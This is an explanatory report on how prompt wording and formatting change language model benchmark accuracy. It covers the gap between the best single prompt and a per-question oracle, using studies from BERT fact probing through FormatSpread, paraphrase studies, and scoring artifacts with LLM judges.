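# How much prompt wording changes language model accuracy, and how far one prompt for a task falls short of the best prompt for each question

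## What is being measured: prompts, questions and the oracle gap

A large language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Researchers usually test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. The prompt rarely contains only the question. Testers also write an instruction, sometimes add solved examples, and choose the punctuation and layout. These choices affect accuracy, so two laboratories can test the same model on the same questions and report different figures.

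This report covers how much accuracy changes when only the prompt changes, and how much is lost by using one prompt for a whole task when the model may get a particular question right under one prompt and wrong under another. The first matters to people who read benchmark tables, because rival models often score only a few points apart. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could put any of the models they compared at the top of a ranking by changing one character in the prompt. The second matters more to people who write prompts, who may as well keep improving a single good prompt if the loss is small but should consider fitting the prompt to the question if it is large.

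### What a prompt contains, and what studies change

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists the usual parts of a prompt: a directive (the instruction or question), examples of the task done correctly, a required output format, style instructions, a role for the model, and any additional information it needs. It also distinguishes a prompt from a prompt template. "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}" is a template, and filling the slot with a tweet makes a prompt. A task-level prompt is a template or instruction that stays the same for every question in a task. A per-question prompt is one that a person or program chose or wrote for a single question; papers also call these prompts instance-level or query-dependent.

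*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Each request began with a system prompt, a message placed before the user's text, which told the model it was a very intelligent assistant. Then came a prefix ("What is the correct answer to this question"), the question with its four lettered choices, and a suffix that specified the format of the reply. For a given prompt, only the question and its choices changed from one request to the next. The report varied the prompt by changing the prefix to "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", or by dropping the suffix.

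Those prefixes change the task instruction, which is one of five things that studies vary. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models hold up when prompts change, tabulates eleven earlier studies, seven of which changed the instructions. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers 120 tasks and five chat models, with 3.24 million combinations of prompt and question.

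Other studies keep the wording fixed and change punctuation or layout. Su and colleagues changed only the character separating the worked examples, testing 30 options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" as the separator and 32.97% with "?". In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) changed the layout by moving the instruction away from the text it applied to, without changing the task. When the task was to label a short news item or judge the sentiment of a single sentence, the accuracy of five small models fell by 6 to 47 points. On two benchmarks of longer reasoning questions, the same move changed accuracy by at most about six points in either direction. They suggest that models may treat a lone sentence separated from its instruction as text to continue rather than classify, but they did not test this.

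A third line of work rewords the question itself. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) keep the instructions fixed and change, for example, "What is the capital of France?" to "Which city is France's capital?"

The worked examples can also vary in number, content and order. Su and colleagues report that, in a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues, shuffling the examples alone caused large changes in accuracy, and the best order for one model often did not carry over to another. Finally, a prompt can specify a method, most often step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

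Many experiments mix several of these and report a single figure for "prompt sensitivity". Karmakar and Chatterjee used five variants: a paraphrase, a moved instruction, three worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a version that leaves the instruction implicit. They had to drop the step-by-step variant from their overall measure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it seemed to cut accuracy from 70–90% to 10–20%. Most of the drop came from their scoring program, which looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. A different scoring rule removed most of the drop.

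### The question-by-prompt table

Nearly every number in this field comes from one kind of table. Each row is a question, each column is a prompt, and a cell holds 1 if the model answered that question correctly under that prompt and 0 if it did not. The set of prompts in the columns is the prompt pool. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, set this out formally. In slightly different notation, let $Y_{qp}$ be the cell for question $q$ and prompt $p$, and let there be $N$ questions. The accuracy of prompt $p$ is the average of its column:

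$$S_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} Y_{qp}$$

The best single prompt is the one with the highest $S_p$. The spread is the highest $S_p$ minus the lowest, in percentage points. Maia Polo and colleagues credit this measure to Sclar and colleagues.

To see what one prompt for everything leaves behind, imagine a chooser that knows the answer key and may pick a different column for each row. It counts a question as solved if any prompt in the pool produced a correct answer. This is the hindsight oracle, and its accuracy is

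$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \max_{p} Y_{qp}$$

The oracle gap is $H$ minus the accuracy of the best single prompt.

In an invented example, a model is given ten questions under each of three prompts. It solves questions 1 to 7 under prompt A, questions 3 to 8 under prompt B, and questions 1 to 4 and question 9 under prompt C.

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Any prompt | Every prompt |
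|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 20% |

Prompt A has the highest accuracy, at 70%, and prompt C has the lowest, at 50%, so the spread is 20 points. The hindsight oracle reaches 90%, so the oracle gap is also 20 points. That gap consists of questions 8 and 9, which A gets wrong and at least one other prompt gets right. Only C gets question 9 right, despite having the lowest score. Questions 3 and 4 are the only ones that every prompt gets right.

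The spread and the oracle gap are both 20 points here by coincidence. If two prompts each solve five of the ten questions, with no overlap, the spread is zero and the oracle gap is 50 points. If one prompt solves questions 1 to 7 and another solves only 1 to 3, the spread is 40 points and the oracle gap is zero, because the better prompt solves everything the worse one does. A large spread shows that choosing a prompt carelessly can lower accuracy a lot, but not whether different questions need different prompts.

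Both numbers also depend on both the pool of prompts and the model. Without prompt C, the spread and the oracle gap in the example both fall to 10 points. Adding a prompt can never shrink the spread or lower the oracle, but it can close the oracle gap. A fourth prompt that solved questions 1 to 9 would bring the gap to zero and widen the spread to 40 points. So a spread from thirty unusual separators and a spread from four sensible paraphrases do not measure the same thing. Maia Polo and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole distribution of $S_p$ over a pool. They read its median as typical performance, its 95% point as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and its 5% point as what a novice might get. Evaluating 100 templates in full means running the benchmark 100 times, but their method estimates such points on MMLU with about as much computation as two runs.

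The oracle gap can never be negative, because the best available prompt for each question does at least as well on that question as any fixed prompt, and so also on average. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) gives one formula for the prompt that is best on average over a dataset of arithmetic problems and another for the prompt that is best for each question. It also notes that anyone who benchmarks several prompts on the same questions already has the table of results needed for this comparison. In ordinary use the correct answers are unknown, so a method that picks a prompt for each question, called a selector or a router, has to predict which one will work. On a given table, the oracle gap is the most that a selector limited to those prompts could add to the accuracy of the best single prompt.

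Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), uses the same table to measure how much of the variation a fixed ranking of prompts would explain. The per-question span is the best score minus the worst on each question, averaged over questions. In the example, the model answers seven questions correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others, so the span is 70 points, against a spread of 20. A fixed ranking therefore leaves 1 − 20/70, or 71%, of the variation unexplained. Sadrieh fine-tuned four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 unfamiliar datasets, where the unexplained share averaged 54%. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was the main exception at 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

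That 54% overstates how much accuracy a selector could gain. In the example, the per-question span is 50 points larger than the spread, but only 20 of those points are the oracle gap. The other 30 are the difference between the 50% of questions that the worst single prompt solves and the 20% that every prompt solves. They measure how unreliable the model is when the wording changes, but no choice of prompt could turn them into extra accuracy.

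*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a table whose columns are models instead of prompts. In one run, the best single model solved 249 of 294 questions and the oracle solved 280, a gap of 31 questions, or 10.5 percentage points. Using the best model for each type of task recovered 19 of the 31, and the other 12 required switching models within a task type. The gap for prompts can be split the same way, which is useful in practice because it is much easier to provide a separate prompt for each type of question than for each individual question.

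### When the question itself changes

An instruction has a column in the table because the same words accompany every question. A paraphrase of a question has no column because it fits only that question. For example, "Which city is France's capital?" can't be used to ask question 2. The third rewording of question 1 and the third rewording of question 2 share only a number, so an average over them is not the score of any prompt. Studies that paraphrase questions therefore have no best single prompt to compare with.

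In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, the benchmark's original wording is one of the versions of each question, so ordinary benchmark accuracy must lie between the share of questions the model solves under every version and the share it solves under at least one. The distance from ordinary accuracy up to the higher figure resembles an oracle gap, with two differences. Closing it would require rewriting each question well, rather than choosing an instruction. It is also measured from the wording the benchmark's writers used, whereas the oracle gap is measured from the best prompt in the pool. A lower starting point makes the gap larger. In the ten-question example, the distance to the oracle would be 40 points if measured from prompt C instead of prompt A.

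Some studies fall in between. Romanou and colleagues apply one rule, such as adding typos, to every question. The wording differs between questions, but because they share the rule, the rule has its own column and score.

### Repeated answers and held-out questions

So far each cell has been a fixed 0 or 1, but real models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. This variation is called sampling noise. Because of it, Meincke and colleagues asked the model every question 100 times per prompt, even though they had set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. Faghih and colleagues also turned off random sampling, but repeated runs of the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, which they attribute to the software that runs the models.

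A cell is then better treated as a probability of success. The fair target for a selector is the one-prompt ceiling, which is the expected accuracy if each question gets one attempt with the prompt most likely to succeed on it. The hindsight oracle scores higher because it gets one attempt per prompt in the pool, and some of its successes are luck.

The measured accuracy of the best single prompt is also likely to be a little too high, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. This matters most for prompt optimisers, programs that search for a better task-level prompt by scoring candidates on example questions. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, define the goal as the template with the highest average score on a validation set, but that score is a poor guide to how well the template will do on other questions. Scoring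 the template on held-out questions, which were not used to write or select it, avoids this bias. The experiments in *p1* (2026), for instance, optimise a prompt on 64 training questions and report its accuracy on a separate benchmark. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) describes two runs in which a language model rewrote a whole question-answering program, including its prompt. In both, the final version scored lower on the held-out test than on the validation questions.

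## Fact-completion prompts for BERT (2019): an early oracle measurement

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, compared one prompt per task with a hindsight oracle years before chat models became common. They mainly tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it to predict hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books, not to chat or follow instructions, so the natural way to test its knowledge is to give it a sentence with a blank.

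### The LAMA test

The sentences came from LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). LAMA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation, for example "[S] was born in [O]". To test a fact, they filled in the subject and left the object blank. BERT then ranked about 21,000 candidate words, and the fact counted as known if the right word came first. They kept only facts with one-word answers, because predicting longer answers requires extra settings that would have made it harder to measure what BERT knew.

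In the question-by-prompt table, each relation is a task and each fact is a question. The template "was born in" has one column because it fits every person in the birthplace relation, but it can't be used to ask which company makes a car, so every relation needs its own columns. Jiang and colleagues used the largest part of LAMA, which has about 34,000 facts from Wikidata in 41 relations. They computed accuracy within each relation and averaged the 41 results. A "single prompt" in their experiments therefore means one prompt per relation.

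With the hand-written templates, BERT-base (110 million parameters) scored 31.1% and BERT-large (340 million) scored 32.3%. A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0%.

Petroni and colleagues knew their templates were not the best possible. For some relations, they had found that some alternative templates did better and others did worse. They argued that they were measuring a lower bound on what the models know, much as a database query returns nothing if a user types "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-For". Jiang and colleagues set out to raise that bound by finding better prompts automatically.

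### Mined and paraphrased prompts

Their first method mined prompts from Wikipedia. For each relation, they collected sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words in between. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "x was born in y". This fails for sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris", where the word that expresses the relation comes before both names. So they also used a parser to find the shortest chain of grammatical dependencies linking the two names, and kept the whole phrase it spanned, which gives "capital of x is y". Mining produces varied wordings, but some don't express the relation, since a frequent pattern may be just "x, y".

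The second method paraphrased an existing prompt, either the hand-written template or the best mined prompt, by translating it into German and back. For example, "x shares a border with y" might become "x adjoins y". The method produced seven German versions and seven English versions of each, then ranked the 49 candidates by the translation models' probabilities.

Both methods kept 40 prompts per relation. Jiang and colleagues then chose among them using about 950 Wikidata facts per relation, none of which appeared in the test.

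### One prompt, an ensemble, or any prompt

The simplest way to use the 40 prompts was to take the one with the highest accuracy on the training facts. The alternative was an ensemble, which combines the model's answers to several prompts. In the rank-based version, they took the top $K$ prompts for a relation $r$ and gave each candidate answer $y$ for a subject $x$ the score

$$s(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log P(y \mid x, t_{r,i})$$

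where $t_{r,i}$ is the prompt ranked $i$-th and $P$ is the probability that BERT gives to $y$ in the blank. The candidate with the highest score wins. Because the formula averages logarithms, a word that looks very unlikely under even one prompt takes a heavy penalty.

The second ensemble replaced $1/K$ with a weight for each of the 40 prompts, learned from the training facts. The weights differed between relations but were the same for every fact within a relation. Most of the weight tended to go to one prompt. For the religion relation, "x who converted to y" got 0.615 of the total.

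Finally, they computed the hindsight oracle for each pool. The table gives their accuracies in percent. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the oracle gap and the share of it that the learned ensemble closed.

| Model | Prompt pool | Single prompt | Top-3 ensemble | Learned ensemble | Oracle | Oracle gap (points) | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Mined | 31.4 | 34.2 | 38.9 | 50.7 | 19.3 | 39% |
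| BERT-base | Mined + hand-written | 31.6 | 35.9 | 39.6 | 52.6 | 21.0 | 38% |
| BERT-base | Paraphrases of mined | 32.7 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 48.1 | 15.4 | 23% |
| BERT-base | Paraphrases of hand-written | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 47.9 | 13.8 | 23% |
| BERT-large | Mined | 37.0 | 37.0 | 43.7 | 54.4 | 17.4 | 39% |
| BERT-large | Mined + hand-written | 39.4 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 16.7 | 27% |
| BERT-large | Paraphrases of mined | 37.8 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 51.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
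| BERT-large | Paraphrases of hand-written | 35.9 | 37.3 | 38.0 → 38.8 | 50.0 | 14.1 | 21% |

In the last row, 38.0 is the score of a top-5 ensemble and 38.8 that of the learned one, which the final column uses.

On BERT-base, searching for a better single prompt gained 0.3 to 3.0 points over the hand-written templates, and the oracle scored another 14 to 21 points higher. Plain averaging closed at most a fifth of that gap. On BERT-large with mined prompts, it closed none of the gap, and averaging five prompts instead of three lowered accuracy to 36.4%. Learned weights did better, closing 16% to 39% of the gap.

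The mined pools had higher oracles than the paraphrased ones, probably because their prompts differ more. But a varied pool does not guarantee a good single prompt. When Jiang and colleagues edited the prompts word by word to suit BERT in a side experiment, the oracle rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but accuracy with the single prompt fell from 31.9% to 30.2%. They suspected that some edited prompts had overfitted the training facts.

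The single prompt is the one that did best on the training facts. Another prompt in the pool may have done better on the test facts, in which case the oracle gap as this report defines it would be somewhat smaller. The ensembles run BERT once per prompt and mix the results instead of selecting one prompt. The mixture can rank first a word that no single prompt ranked first, so the oracle is not a strict ceiling on the ensembles' accuracy.

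### One-word changes and lucky guesses

BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second as completions of "DirectX is developed by", but ranked Microsoft first for "DirectX is created by". Failing the first prompt is therefore poor evidence that BERT lacks the fact. Changing "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on players' positions by 23.2 points, and changing "created" to "made" in "x was created in y" raised accuracy by 10.8 points.

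Jiang and colleagues concluded that a score from one prompt is only a lower bound on what a model knows, and that 39.6% was a tighter bound for BERT-base than 31.1%. But BERT can also get a fact right by guessing, and a better prompt may only improve its guesses, so 39.6% may not be a tighter bound.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this by splitting the LAMA facts into "easy" and "hard" ones. A fact was easy if a simple classifier, or a BERT with its learned knowledge partly or wholly erased, could get it right after training on other facts of the same relation. On the player-position relation, nearly all the gain from the paraphrased prompt came from easy facts, where accuracy rose from 1.3% to 56.7%. Accuracy on hard facts rose from 0.0% to 0.2%. Across all relations, the best paraphrased prompts added 5.5 points on easy facts and 1.3 on hard ones.

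They also found that inserting "a" into "x has the position of y" made BERT answer "bishop" for 50.9% of the people in that relation, up from 9.5%. "Bishop" is the correct answer for 27.3% of them.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, argued that better prompts mostly score higher because the answers they tend to produce happen to match those common in the test. For the relation "work location", the mined prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, against 11.01% for "x used to work in y", even though the first prompt is about birthplace. They built a new dataset with the same relations, in which every answer is equally common. BERT-large's accuracy with the hand-written templates fell from 30.36% to 16.47%, although its predictions were distributed much as before. So a good deal of even the original lower bound comes from guessing.

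Jiang and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. They noted that French is the answer to more than half the questions about native language, and reported a second score that gives every distinct answer equal weight. Always giving the most common answer earns only 2.2% on that score. On BERT-base, the hand-written templates scored 22.8%, and no single prompt from any of the paper's pools beat them. The learned ensemble reached 26.6% and the oracle 38.0%.

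Jiang and colleagues also tested a harder version of LAMA, which leaves out facts that a person's or thing's name gives away. On this version, the learned ensemble of mined prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 21.3% with hand-written prompts to 28.7%. This improvement does not rule out guessing from common answers, since Zhong and colleagues report that always giving the most common answer scores 23.8%. On a smaller set of facts with only three relations, the gains were under one point.

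Guessing inflates the oracle's accuracy more than any single prompt's. Suppose one prompt leads BERT to answer "London" for nearly everyone and another leads it to answer "Paris". The oracle then gets credit for every fact whose answer is either city, even if BERT has no information about where the person lived. BERT's ranking for a given prompt is fixed, so these lucky hits are not sampling noise. Zhong and colleagues scored single prompts on the hard facts but did not compute an oracle for them, so it is unclear how much of the 14-to-21-point gap would remain on those facts.

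### The same measurement on later models

Most later language models write from left to right, so they cannot use the words that follow a blank. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, worked around this with the instruction "Predict the [MASK] in each sentence in one word." They expanded LAMA to 100 templates per relation, five written by hand and the rest paraphrased by GPT-4, and repeated the measurement on BERT and several models from 2023 and 2024.

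For the version of BERT that Zhao and colleagues tested most closely, the average template scored 13.6%, the best template per relation 45.0%, and the oracle 66.4%. On the same three measures, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 34.3%, 71.0% and 87.6% with the instruction alone, and 72.7%, 77.3% and 86.3% when the prompt also included four solved examples in the same template. The examples removed most of the difference between an average template and the best one, and cut the oracle gap from 16.6 points to 9.0. Zhao and colleagues took the remaining gap as a sign that the best template differs from fact to fact. The caution about guessing also applies to these oracles.

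The 2019 experiment tested only one-word facts, so it did not cover many of the ways wording can affect later models. BERT did not have to interpret an instruction, follow an answer format or reason in steps. Wording can affect all three in models that follow instructions, so a large oracle gap on a mathematics benchmark may have nothing to do with retrieving stored facts.

The lower-bound argument has held up well for facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage it came from, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, including two that reversed the relation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning.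 When models reasoned first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not directly know.

Their standard counts a fact as known only if the model succeeds on every wording, whereas Jiang's oracle requires success on just one. Even the oracle may underestimate what a model has stored. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model can score a correct answer above the wrong ones but fail to produce it even after extensive sampling.

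## Formatting changes and the 76-point spread: how much came from scoring

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, who changed the words of a prompt, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, such as capital letters, colons, line breaks and the labels on answer options. On one task, this moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model Meta released in 2023, by 76 percentage points. Later researchers argued that much of this kind of sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers.

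### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst formats

Each prompt in these experiments contained an instruction, one or five worked examples, and the question. The format is the layout that the examples and the question share, such as "Passage: [text] Answer: [text]". Sclar and colleagues' method, FormatSpread, splits a format into parts. Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a slot for text, and another string joins the fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style (A, 1 or I) and a wrapper, such as "(A)" or "[A]".

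Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields and descriptors and differ only in casing, separators, spacing and item labels. "PASSAGE:: [text], ANSWER:: [text]" is equivalent to the example above, but replacing "Passage" with "Story" would break the equivalence. Other rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break inside a field when the fields themselves share a line. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. Sclar and colleagues kept the worked examples and their order fixed for each task. They admit that people would seldom write some of the formats, such as those with double colons.

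Testing every format on every question is expensive. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, it would take 800,000 answers. FormatSpread instead uses Thompson sampling, a method for problems like that of a gambler who must decide which of many slot machines to keep playing. For each format $i$, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. After $S_i$ right answers in $N_i$ attempts, the distribution is

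$$\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\; \beta + N_i - S_i)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set a starting guess equal to the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, the program draws one random value from every distribution, takes the format with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new questions and updates its counts. Formats that do badly early on therefore get few further tests.

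Half of the budget goes to finding the best format in this way. The other half goes to finding the worst, starting from the counts collected in the first half and choosing the format with the lowest draw each round. With a budget of 51,200 answers, the estimated spread was within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats gave an estimate within four points.

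### What the 76 points refers to

Sclar and colleagues compared ten random formats per task for most models, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The 76-point spread is the difference between the best and worst formats on a single task for Llama 2 13B. The median spread was only 7.5 points, and the average was about 10. Still, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

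| Model | Formats per task | Scoring | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Falcon models | 10 | Probability ranking | 7.5 | 76 (Llama 2 13B) |
| Llama 2 70B, one worked example | 320 | Probability ranking | 17.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 320 | Exact prefix matching | 6.4 | 56.2 |

The larger model had a larger spread, but that spread was measured over 32 times as many formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

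The scoring method also affects the spread. In probability ranking, the program picks the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability. In exact prefix matching, the model writes a reply, and the program checks whether it begins with the right answer. The 76-point spread was measured with probability ranking, so replies in the wrong layout can't explain it. With exact prefix matching, the median spread over ten formats rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Part of the increase came from replies that matched none of the permitted answers. The share of replies that matched any permitted answer, right or wrong, correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.96.

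On one task, the scoring rule determined which format was better as well as by how much. The task asks for the type of stereotype in a passage, with four possible labels. With probability ranking, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the format with colons probably pushed the model towards a wrong label. In the companion table for exact prefix matching, the format with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2% without them.

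Sclar and colleagues also found that when one format beat another on one model, the same order held on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Changing the format could therefore change which model scored higher. In 14% of comparisons between two formats, Llama 2 13B led Llama 2 70B by at least two points with one format and trailed it by at least two points with the other.

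### Paraphrased instructions and model rankings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied rankings on a larger scale and varied the wording of the instruction. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 instructions per task on LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and 175 on BIG-bench Hard, which has harder reasoning problems. For 14 more tasks, they used 7 to 12 human-written instructions. They tested 20 models on the 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and question.

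Kendall's W measures how closely the model rankings agreed across instructions, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one instruction and ninth with another. The ranking also depended on whether models were compared by their best instruction or by their average. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B Instruct scored 74% with its best instruction, which tied it for first place, but it averaged 17% over all instructions.

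Very small edits could have large and opposite effects on related models. In "Write a word that excludes the letter...", changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81% and lowered Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. The example scores from this task are all multiples of 1/26, so each seems to be based on one question per letter of the alphabet. That is a small sample, but a rise from 19% to 81% is still 16 more correct answers out of 26.

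Some of these scores look like scoring failures. Nous-Hermes scored 4% on a version of the task that ended in a full stop and 65% when a colon replaced it. Most English words lack any given letter, so a model that ignored the letter and wrote a common word should score far above 4%. So Nous-Hermes probably wrote something that the scoring script did not accept. Mizrahi and colleagues used LMENTRY's script for these tasks. For the BIG-bench tasks they used exact string matching, which they call "somewhat strict" but fair.

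Newer models have since replaced every model in both studies, so their figures describe the systems of 2022 and 2023 better than current ones.

### How a right answer becomes a wrong one

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from the scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial models from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They then compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a language model.

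For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method was log-likelihood scoring, also called probability ranking, which does not let the model finish its reply. One template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that knows the answer is B will probably begin with "I". If the program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next word, all four may be tiny. If A has a probability of 0.002 and B has 0.001, the program records A and marks the model wrong, although the model would have written "I have chosen option B".

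Rigid answer matching causes a different kind of scoring error. NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, scores a reply by the words it shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only "years" matches, and the reply gets half marks. Another template might lead the same model to write the number as "50", and the higher score would make it look as if the wording had changed what the model knows. A prompt optimiser's scores have the same kind of error when a length limit cuts off a reply before it reaches the answer.

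Hua and colleagues instead gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B had ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The best and worst of 12 normally distributed scores lie about 3.3 standard deviations apart, so that corresponds to a spread of roughly 1.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation.)

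On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the usual scoring program gave results about as stable as the judge's. It simplifies formulas and checks whether two expressions are equal.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models to see whether only recent ones had become stable. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored the answers, and average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.9%. This suggests that scoring inflated many of the early spreads reported for Llama 2. But they did not rescore the tasks that Sclar and colleagues used, so we don't know how much of the 76-point spread came from scoring.

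### What remained under a judge

Model rankings also became steadier, though less so than the headline figures suggest. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both. Under the usual scoring, only four models could be evaluated on the first four benchmarks, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns. The last column comes from a check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

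| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 | 88% |

Adding the commercial models raised the correlation, probably because they score well above the open ones with any template. Among the four open models, the ranking on GPQA Diamond still depended a good deal on the template.

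On 12% to 48% of questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. These gains and losses mostly cancel out, so average accuracy barely moves. Hua and colleagues read the last column as evidence that the template hardly affects correctness, which holds for average accuracy but not for individual questions. The per-question span on GPQA Diamond is thus 48 points, and the oracle gap can be no larger than that.

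Some of those questions may have changed for reasons other than wording. Hua and colleagues turned off random sampling but did not repeat identical prompts in this check, so the check can't separate the effect of the template from random variation between runs. GPQA has PhD-level questions, and the model they marked on it, Gemma 2 9B, is small, so it may often have been guessing.

### Whether the judge adds errors of its own

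The judge mostly agreed with the students. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 over all six benchmarks. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students' agreement with each other there was only slightly higher, at 0.69 on a similar scale. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o mini left the results on ARC-Challenge almost unchanged, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points with Gemini as judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o mini. If both judges saw the same replies, most of the variation measured with Gemini as judge came from the judging.

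Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, respond to Hua and colleagues. They argue that if a judge is to remove prompt sensitivity from benchmark scores, someone has to measure how sensitive the judge is to its own prompt. They collected 880 items with human labels and gave each one to 25 judges under two equivalent instructions. For checking facts, one instruction was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and the other was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

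A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. The researchers therefore sent each instruction twice and subtracted the judge's agreement between repeats from its agreement between the two wordings. They do not interpret the result for judges whose repeats agree less than 90% of the time, because rewording can lower such a noisy judge's agreement only a little further, which would make the judge look stable.

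Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, but only two of the drops met their own threshold for practical importance. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when the judge rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Such measurements can easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one instruction swapped the meanings of YES and NO, which inflated every judge's disagreement, and they withdrew it after review.

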